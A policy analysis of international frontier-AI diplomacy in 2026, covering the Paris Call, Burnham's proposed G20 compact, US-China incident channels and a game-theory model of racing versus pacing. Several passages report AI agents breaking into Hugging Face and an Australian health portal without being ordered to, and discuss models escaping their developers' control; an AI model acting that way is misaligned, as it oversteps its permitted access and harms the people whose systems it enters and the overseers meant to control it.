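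Only two G7 countries, Canada and Germany, were among the first 20. Britain, South Korea, France and India, which had hosted the AI summits so far, were all missing. Leaders had returned to frontier risk, but most of those who moved first in 2026 were not the ones who had led in 2023.

The policies Canada cites do not closely match the call that its prime minister, Mark Carney, endorsed. Carney had also spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board to regulate AI. Two days after the text appeared, reporters asked his AI minister, Evan Solomon, whether Canada was leading these efforts. Karadeglija reports that Solomon pointed to domestic legislation, including proposed rules on chatbots, and to C$150 million for Yoshua Bengio's work on safer AI. The money is probably more useful than another declaration, but the chatbot rules address a different problem from the call.

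The Security Council took up AI on 23 September, when Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed its members. Bengio was also due to speak. The meeting gave the company heads a chance to repeat their warnings to diplomats who usually deal with wars, including those of the United States and China, two of the Council's five permanent members. The briefing did not oblige states to do anything. A binding resolution would have needed American consent, and Trump had just rejected any global plan for AI. The list that opens the Paris Call includes the meeting.

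### The Paris Call

Macron held his meeting on 9 November, partly by video, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. The leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom took part, along with the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, according to ABC Color. The UN and the OECD sent representatives. Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* reported that the list of participants included no official representative of the European Union, which has more extensive binding rules for frontier models than anyone else Macron might have invited.

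The resulting text is more detailed than the September call. Governments, developers and researchers promised to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models, drawing on the international network of testing institutes. Evaluators would focus on cyber attacks, nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical dangers, and loss of control. The signatories would publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and collect them in one public repository. If they did this properly, a health ministry in a small country could compare two models without hiring its own testers.

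Signatories also promised better early warning of serious incidents and agreed to study a special mechanism for international cooperation. Developers promised to disclose risks, provide ways to interrupt their models, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and strengthen internal oversight. Governments planned confidential channels for whistleblowers and said they would clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including across borders. According to ABC Color, the French presidency claimed this was the first declaration of its kind to bring together commitments from companies. That claim is hard to reconcile with the Seoul summit, where 16 companies made more precise commitments two and a half years earlier.

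The six countries that signed at first were France, Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The ten companies were Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Sabah's *Ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri birleşti! Yapay zekaya karşı 3 kritik hamle* (2026) takes these names from the Canadian prime minister's office, which also listed four civil society and research groups, including SaferAI and Bengio's LawZero. Some reports mention only seven companies, which is the number whose executives joined the meeting.

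It is less clear whether Japan endorsed the declaration. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* includes Japan among the first endorsers, but the Canadian list does not. According to Libnanews, Japanese prime minister Sanae Takaichi took part and said that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. The declaration stayed open, so Japan may have joined shortly afterwards, or a reporter may have mistaken a participant for a signatory. Britain also took part but was not among the first six endorsers.

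The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Google and Meta had both made the Seoul commitments, so their absence is a step back. The companies that signed are not necessarily more careful. Mistral signed but, unlike Google and Meta, still had no published safety framework at the end of 2025.

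CeSIA, a French AI safety centre that had helped to organise the red lines campaign, complained that the Paris Call was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The signatories agreed no shared limits on risk, so a company can publish an alarming test result in the approved format and still release the model. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a technology law centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up.

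The organisers could have learned from Seoul, where companies had to publish their frameworks by the next summit and most did. Macron could easily have set a deadline, and outsiders could have used it to see who was late.

### Dublin and Bridgetown

EU leaders met in Dublin four days after the Paris meeting. Geoffrey Hinton briefed them, but their preparatory note had dealt largely with Europe's dependence on foreign technology. The clearest result was an agreement to discuss AI again in February, as the European Council cannot pass laws.

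The Bridgetown summit of 23 November had a much broader agenda. Its hosts, Mia Mottley and António Guterres, called for wider access to AI as well as a global safety framework. They had never planned to negotiate a text. The summit kept frontier risk in the news for another week and gave smaller countries a hearing they had not had at Macron's meeting, where Sierra Leone was the only low-income participant.

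### Burnham's plans for the G20

Andy Burnham went further than any other leader that autumn in connecting what he said about AI to his own government's work. On 30 November he appeared before the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, and set out four principles, or guardrails:

- people keep control of AI systems, can tell when something is going wrong and can step in;
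- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves the public, and its most dangerous uses stay out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham wants the G20 to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. The leaders' summit there is on 27 and 28 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. He admitted the world could not wait that long to act, so he wants the talks to start at once. Carney welcomed the plan the next day, as El Balad's *كارني يرحب بمبادرة رئيس الوزراء البريطاني لتعزيز التعاون الدولي بشأن الذكاء الاصطناعي* reported.

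Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked the AI Security Institute to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meeting in Florida. The Budget provided another £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement doesn't give separate figures for the three, so the amount for safety is unclear, as it was with Rishi Sunak's original £100 million.

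Burnham had several reasons for speaking when he did. One was a letter he had received the night before from the directors of the AI Security Institute. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) told him that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them, but called themselves "highly uncertain". They also wrote that there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

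Press coverage of the letter removed some of that uncertainty. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that the directors wrote that the prospect of AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript published by one of the MPs (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*), those words are Burnham's own comment, made between two passages he quoted. The difference matters because other governments may treat a finding by the testers as stronger evidence than a prime minister's impression.

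Burnham had also spoken to Amodei and Hassabis two days earlier, and told the MPs that even people in the companies were becoming worried. A cyber attack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham said its speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI, though investigators had not yet identified them. He also said the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The increase may partly reflect organisations becoming readier to blame AI and to report such attacks after months of alarming news.

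Other British officials had been saying similar things. Earlier in November the cyber security centre had warned the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years, and Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, had called for more international cooperation on testing, according to Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026).

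Liam Byrne, the MP who published the transcript, raised a problem with the third guardrail, saying that Anthropic had recently blacked out much of the evidence an outside evaluator had published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that he had been talking to the companies directly. He has suggested placing independent experts inside the laboratories, but someone would still have to decide what those experts may publish.

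Burnham's first real test will be the G20 summit at Trump's golf resort near Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump set a narrow agenda of deregulation, energy security and new technologies, and did not invite South Africa, whose president had signed the September call, according to Mediafax's *Putin l-a refuzat pe Trump*. The heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank were not invited either, Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) reported. In July, Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (2026) cited sources who saw the event chiefly as a setting for Trump to meet Xi Jinping. Burnham could introduce his compact under the agenda item on new technologies, but Trump, the host, has written that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

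### Promises, institutions and law

The texts of autumn 2026 look more alike once their promises are set apart from anything that would outlast the meeting.

| Text or meeting | Promises and requests | Institution | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control, 21 September | Testing before release, outside evaluation, shared incident reports | States to explore a new one | None |
| Paris Call, 9 November | Common evaluation framework, public results, ways to interrupt models | Signatories to study a cooperation mechanism | Governments to clarify liability |
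| EU leaders in Dublin, 13 November | Return to AI on 5 February 2027 | None new | None new; the AI Act already applies |
| Bridgetown summit, 23 November | Hosts' appeal for a global framework and wider access | Guterres' proposals only | None |
| Burnham's statement, 30 November | G20 compact by November 2027 | Cabinet committee on AI | Cyber security bill, not yet passed |

The White House Accord of 29 September would belong in the first column as well, since nobody can enforce it.

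Burnham's bill is the only new law in the table with a near-term date, and it regulates potential targets of attacks rather than AI developers. It would toughen the rules for hospitals, energy companies, water suppliers and data centres, and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours. These measures are sensible whether or not an attacker uses AI, but they would not give the AI Security Institute access to a model that a company wanted to withhold.

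Most of the binding rules on frontier developers date from years when leaders were paying less attention and their declarations were shifting towards growth and access. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, California passed its law on safety frameworks in 2025, and New York followed that December. Legislators and officials did most of the work. A fall in leaders' interest therefore does less damage than it seems to if laws are already in progress. Without such laws, renewed interest may produce only declarations. In the three most detailed texts of the autumn, Støre and Stubb, Macron, and Burnham all call for outside evaluation and incident reporting. None of the texts sets a capability threshold, a task governments took on in Seoul.

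### Argument or incidents?

Leaders wrote less about frontier AI risk in 2025 than in 2023, even though the case for concern was much better documented. The first full International AI Safety Report appeared in January 2025, just before the Paris summit, and an unusually large number of Nobel laureates backed the red lines campaign.

A harmful incident was not enough by itself either. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, with the model carrying out most of the operation. Governments still left risk out of the New Delhi declaration three months later. The incidents of summer 2026 were different because nobody at OpenAI or Anthropic had told the agents to enter those outside systems. The companies admitted this at about the same time as their executives were asking for a slowdown.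 A government can treat a Chinese hacking campaign as an ordinary security matter, but an attack that nobody ordered is harder to classify.

The dates also suggest that the summer's incidents don't explain everything. The Évian lunch took place in June, after it had become clear what Anthropic's Mythos model could do to computer security and the Trump administration had cut off foreigners' access to it. Burnham promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20's agenda, two months before the attack on the pensions department. In 2023, leaders became interested without any comparable accident, after they had been able to try ChatGPT themselves. In each case, there was something a leader could see without taking an expert's word for it.

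Argument seems to have mattered more for what leaders asked for. Proposals for testing before release, outside evaluators, thresholds and incident reports were all circulating by 2024. Støre and Stubb could assemble them into a text within days because researchers and officials had already worked them out, so researchers who felt ignored in 2025 may have been more useful than they thought. The attack on Hugging Face made the request urgent but added almost nothing to its content.

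However, when incidents drive their attention, leaders tend to prepare for the kind of harm they have just seen. The most concrete measures of late 2026, such as Burnham's bill and the plan for Britain's cyber defences due on 9 December, concern hacking. An AI-assisted epidemic might kill far more people, but nobody has had to deal with one, so a minister who wants money to prepare for it has no past case to show the cabinet.

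It is also hard to generalise from four years in which leaders' attention rose, fell and came back only once. Trump returned to office in January 2025, in the middle of the decline, and a different American president might have kept frontier risk in the G7's texts even without an incident.

### After the news fades

Frontier risk may stay in the news for some time. According to IBTimes UK, Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, told the BBC that he expected a large number of hacking incidents in 2027, some of them extremely severe. But relying on further accidents to keep presidents interested would be a very bad plan, and people can get used to them.

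Macron's second term ends in spring 2027, and the signatories of the Paris Call have not said who will take charge of it after he leaves. The United States takes over the G7 that year under the usual rotation, so Trump will shape the next text in the series that began at Hiroshima. The Swiss plan no meeting of heads of government at the Geneva summit in June. Between the EU's discussion in February and the Manchester summit in November, leaders have no fixed date on which they will have to answer questions about frontier models. Leaders had no such date for nuclear security after Obama's summits ended in 2016, and officials forgot their countries' promises within two years.

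The most encouraging example is the letter that Burnham read out. It came from the institute that Sunak set up during the previous period of high attention. The institute kept testing models when the summits turned to other subjects, so three years later its directors could give a new prime minister their own assessment. Burnham acknowledged this to the MPs and credited Sunak. He also chose to publish the letter, which another prime minister might not have done. Parliament could remove that choice by requiring the institute to report publicly to the prime minister every six months. A minister would then have to answer questions about the report even in a year when AI got little attention. Regular reporting would be harder for the American equivalent, whose budget is about $10 million, roughly an eighth of the British one, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at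 an AI tipping point* (2026).

The name of Carney's "technology stability" board recalls the Financial Stability Board, which G20 leaders created in 2009 after the banking crisis and which Carney later chaired. The Financial Stability Board's members are finance ministries, central banks and regulators. It cannot force a country to do anything, but it has a permanent staff, checks whether governments have carried out agreed reforms, and still reports to the G20 long after most voters stopped thinking about the crisis. Leaders were able to create it because the crisis had frightened them, but its work has not depended on that fear lasting.

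An AI board of that kind would need something to check, and the Paris Call could provide it. Its signatories could set the Manchester summit as the deadline for every company to put its first results in the public repository, with a list of those that miss it. Compulsory incident reports, like those the EU already requires from developers of the most powerful models, would help even more because they would provide new evidence even in months when no AI agent was in the news.

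## What can be settled without the leaders of the United States and China?

Most of the governments that took up frontier risk again in 2026 have no frontier developer to regulate, because nearly all of those developers are in the United States and China. Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping have dealt with AI directly several times since 2023, at their own meetings rather than at AI summits, but they have agreed on very little.

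### From San Francisco to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit, and agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials met six months later, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. This required little of them, since neither government had announced any plan to let software launch its missiles. They did not settle how far AI may sort and interpret the warnings a president sees before deciding, though AI is probably more likely to help start a nuclear war in this way than by launching missiles itself.

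Xi told Trump in South Korea in October 2025 that their countries could work together on several subjects, including money laundering, AI and infectious diseases, according to The Diplomat's *Trump, Xi Tackle Trade War in ‘Truly Great Meeting’* (2025).

On 20 September 2026, US treasury secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in New York and proposed that each government alert the other to serious AI incidents. The two sides kept export controls on chips out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) describes the meeting as the first dialogue on AI within the two countries' trade consultations. Officials who handle both tariffs and AI can exchange a concession on one for a concession on the other, but a dispute over tariffs could also stop the safety talks.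 The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

Trump received Xi at the White House four days later. Trump had already posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", while Xi said humans should always control its development, according to Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). They still agreed to set up a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on risks and benefits. The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry called it the "China-US AI Dialogue", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

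Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The difference matters only when someone has to write down which systems the channel covers. "Superintelligence" usually means something far more capable than the agents that broke into Hugging Face, so a channel defined by that term could exclude them.

The presidents met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination against AI's safety risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) points out that he did not explain what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate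 them.

Bessent gave the only detail. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that AI should not act alone in major military actions, and that no major operation should start "without a human being involved". This goes beyond the Lima promise, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

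"Major" and "involved" also need definitions. An officer with ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets is involved but hardly controls the decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's army has tried to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. He thought that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. He also said there were still too few concrete scenarios of how an AI error could start or widen a war. American and Chinese officials could write some of these scenarios together without waiting for another summit.

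### What the incident channel would need

If AI agents broke into a Chinese power company's network from servers in Virginia without anyone ordering them to, China might reasonably suspect the American government. A phone call could help, but only if American officials knew what had happened. OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended. An American official asked about the attack during that week could truthfully have said only that he didn't know who was responsible.

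Paul Triolo, a consultant who specialises in Chinese technology policy, therefore thinks both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, he also expects the governments to need dedicated technical staff and an agreed threshold for notifying each other.

Experts differ on where that threshold might be. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning but might produce so many alerts that people stopped reading them. Chan's would produce few alerts, but some would come after the damage had been done.

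Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that both presidents should hear quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems or something similarly critical. Technical staff could handle most of the rest. The channel therefore needed the presidents' approval but would take little of their time afterwards, except in an emergency.

### China's own diplomacy

China has also been building an organisation that does not need American consent. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and Xi promoted it that autumn at a meeting of leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), a group of 21 Pacific economies. Trump had skipped that session, so Xi could present China as the champion of cooperation without an American president there to respond.

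Government representatives signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The 29 signatories include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Ten is fewer than a fifth of Africa's countries, but a useful start for a new body. António Guterres attended the ceremony, which gave the body some standing at the UN.

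EIN Presswire's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial* (2026) describes the organisation as an independent body based in Shanghai, whose broad aims are to promote cooperation and steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The announcement mentions no power to inspect a developer or delay a model. For now the organisation looks more like a way to share technology and gain diplomatic support than a regulator.

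China also wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI, according to a spokesman cited in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. The two aims can be compatible, but a small country with few diplomats may have to choose which meetings to attend.

China has started to organise testers too. Tanner and colleagues report that in July the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology invited organisations around the world to pool their tests and benchmarks for foundation models. China does not belong to the international network of testing institutes. If the two groups develop different methods, an American and a Chinese official could disagree about whether the same model had crossed a threshold.

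Xi has less to lose than Trump from calling for human control, because limits on the most advanced models would mainly restrain the United States, which leads, and help China catch up. He may still be sincere. The Los Angeles Times cites an American official who thought Xi's words reflected growing concern in China about whether either government could contain the technology. An offer to let foreign experts test Chinese models before release would be stronger evidence of sincerity.

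Other countries can work with both the United States and China. Kazakhstan signed the agreement on China's organisation and joined Pax Silica, the American-led partnership on chips and minerals. It also endorsed the September call for control of frontier models. Its government can therefore hear what each group is planning, and perhaps pass ideas between them.

### When a meeting can change conduct

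A small example shows when talks between leaders might make a difference. The numbers are invented for illustration. Two countries each choose whether to pace, meaning to develop AI slowly enough to test it properly, or to race. The table gives the value of each result to one country, and the other country faces the same choice.

| This country's choice | The other paces | The other races |
|---|---|---|
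| Pace | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

Both countries would do best if both paced. But a country that paces alone gets nothing, so each country's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If the other country paces with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pacing is therefore better when *p* is above 2/3.

If a president thinks there is a 50% chance that the other side will pace, pacing is worth 2 and racing 2.5, so he races. If a convincing meeting raises his estimate to 80%, pacing is worth 3.2 and racing 2.8, so he paces. The meeting changes what he expects the other side to do, even though both countries still want the same things as before.

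Now suppose racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3. If the other country paces, a country gets 5 by racing and 4 by pacing. If the other races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better in both cases, so both countries race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 4 they would get if both paced. Trust does not help, because a country that believes the other's promise still does better by breaking its own.

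Verification can help. Suppose inspectors have a two-in-three chance of catching a country that races, early enough for the other to start racing too, so that both end up with 2. Racing against a country that meant to pace is then worth 5 × 1/3 + 2 × 2/3 = 3, the same as in the first version. Inspection also protects a country that paces, because it will usually find out in time to respond if the other is racing. Pacing becomes the better choice when *p* is above 40%, whereas without inspection racing was better however likely the other country was to pace. A penalty that took 2 points from a country for racing alone would also reduce the value of doing so from 5 to 3.

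Which version is closer to reality depends partly on what a lead is worth. Trump said after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins" (quoted in Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). If he is right, 5 may be too low a value for racing alone. If hurrying makes a country likely to lose control of its own systems, the value could be even less than 3.

A lead is also worth less if it does not last. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump put the American lead at one to two years. A rival could shorten it by stealing a model or by distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers. The chance of catching a country that races also matters. Large data centres are hard to hide, but a better training method could speed up development without any new construction for inspectors to see.

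The values probably differ between the two countries. Chris McGuire, a former official on the US National Security Council, told a panel that the United States has an advantage, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both may therefore see a reason to race. McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might already be close to the most the two countries could achieve together.

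The two countries' incentives to keep an agreement also depend on its subject. Bessent has suggested that they discuss how to keep cyber and biological weapons away from non-state groups. Neither country gains if a terrorist gets a pathogen, so a promise to guard against that should be fairly easy to keep. A promise about military AI is harder to keep because a faster decision could win a battle. If China's army wants AI for its speed, the agreement on human involvement is closely connected to competition, although Bessent said the two were unrelated.

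The Shenzhen meeting gave each side mixed evidence about the other's plans. Trump said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", a real change from September. But three days before they met, his government had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips remotely, and Bessent said afterwards that the United States had to stay ahead. Chinese officials would have had little reason to think that American companies were about to slow down.

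### What other countries can do first

Better evidence about loss of control could convince Trump and Xi that a model built in a hurry might escape its developers. Each would then see less to gain from racing. Other countries can help produce that evidence. Chinese and American officials might distrust warnings from each other's institutes, but testers from Singapore or Kenya would have less obvious reasons to exaggerate. They would need access to the models, though, which the companies and their governments could refuse.

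Scientists from smaller countries have done similar work before. In 1976, at Sweden's suggestion, an international group of experts began studying how to detect nuclear explosions from their seismic waves. The group worked for years on technical methods while the great powers kept testing bombs, and its work was ready when governments negotiated a complete test ban in the 1990s. AI testers could likewise work out how to check a promise before anyone makes it.

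Emmanuel Macron wants to use market access as leverage over AI companies. At the time of the Bridgetown summit, 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed his Paris Call, according to dpa-AFX. Requiring companies to agree to the call's principles before selling their models would put pressure on those that have not signed. But a company could agree to the principles and then ignore them, so the rule would do more if companies had to show their test results.

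A shared rule would also help countries too small to bargain alone. Once a company has prepared its test results for the EU, it can send the same file to Canada or Barbados at little extra cost. The more countries ask for the file, the more a company would lose by leaving those markets to avoid the rule.

Conditions on products for sale do not cover models that a company uses only internally, and even a large group of countries would struggle to close this gap. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face during a test, not while serving a European customer. Governments could set conditions for the whole company, so that failing to report a serious accident anywhere would put its sales in their markets at risk. The United States would probably see that as an attempt to govern its territory from abroad.

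Supply chains give a few countries another kind of influence. A Dutch company, ASML, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. In theory, the Netherlands could refuse to supply machines for chips that will go to developers who reject inspections. A refusal would take years to affect the number of chips in use, and the Dutch would be risking one of their most important companies.

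The Netherlands, Germany and the EU all joined Pax Silica in June 2026. Tanner and colleagues report that, in a statement from the group's summit that month, the United States and 34 other countries supported a pro-growth approach to AI. Pax Silica was founded to secure supplies and is led by the United States, so its members are unlikely to use it to plan a boycott of American developers.

Pax Silica could still help with verification. The State Department plans a system to record where chips and minerals come from and track their shipment, starting with a trial in Panama's ports. The system is meant to get goods through customs faster, but its records could also help inspectors looking for an undeclared data centre start tracing where large numbers of advanced chips had gone.

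Countries that host data centres also have influence, because they can write inspection rights into building permits. They may soon have less, because Trump said on 20 November that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States, according to KJZZ.

Other governments can also draft the details. The signatories of the September call could now write down what counts as an incident, how quickly a company must report it, and which test shows that a model has become dangerous enough to require consultation. The United States and China will need to answer similar questions for their own channel. Their officials may find it easier to copy a tested definition than to accept one written by their rival.

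Third countries need to receive such reports directly. VOA reports that an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health data portal. The Australian government would not have received a warning through a line between Washington and Beijing. Australia and its neighbours could set up their own exchange of warnings without permission from the United States or China.

### Rules that miss the main developers

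An obvious objection is that none of this would bind the countries and companies that matter most. Guterres, who strongly supports international rules, said in Bridgetown that the capacity to use AI as a weapon was concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies. Even if Norway and Kenya agreed on a perfect capability threshold, engineers in California and Hangzhou could still train a model that crossed it.

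The nuclear test ban is a warning here too. The experts' methods worked, and most of the world signed the treaty in 1996 or soon after. But the United States and China never ratified it, and the treaty is still not in force because it requires ratification by both.

Rules made without the United States and China could also make them less willing to join later. Trump again promised at the APEC meeting in Shenzhen to oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI, according to WFTV's *APEC serves as a backdrop as big power politics eclipse talk* (2026). He might treat a European sales condition as an attack on American companies and respond with tariffs. The leaders who approved the condition would then have to decide how much trade they were willing to lose to keep it.

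The objection is right about the pace of development. Smaller countries cannot slow down OpenAI or DeepSeek, inspect an American training run or decide how China's army uses AI. Settling those questions requires the two presidents, and probably verification that goes well beyond anything they have discussed in public.

It is much less convincing about what happens after a model leaves the laboratory. A hospital in Kenya can refuse to buy an untested system. Canadian courts can make a company pay for damage in Canada, provided the company has assets there to seize. The EU can demand documents from a developer that wants European customers, whatever Trump and Xi agree to. Smaller countries can also fix security flaws in their own networks, which protects them from criminals as well as from runaway AI agents.

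Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law could give the AI Security Institute the right to examine models the company develops there, including before anyone outside the company has used them. Google might respond by moving the work to California, so Britain could not push too hard. Even so, Andy Burnham has more to bargain with than most of the leaders he hopes to bring to Manchester, and he can use it without waiting for Trump or Xi.
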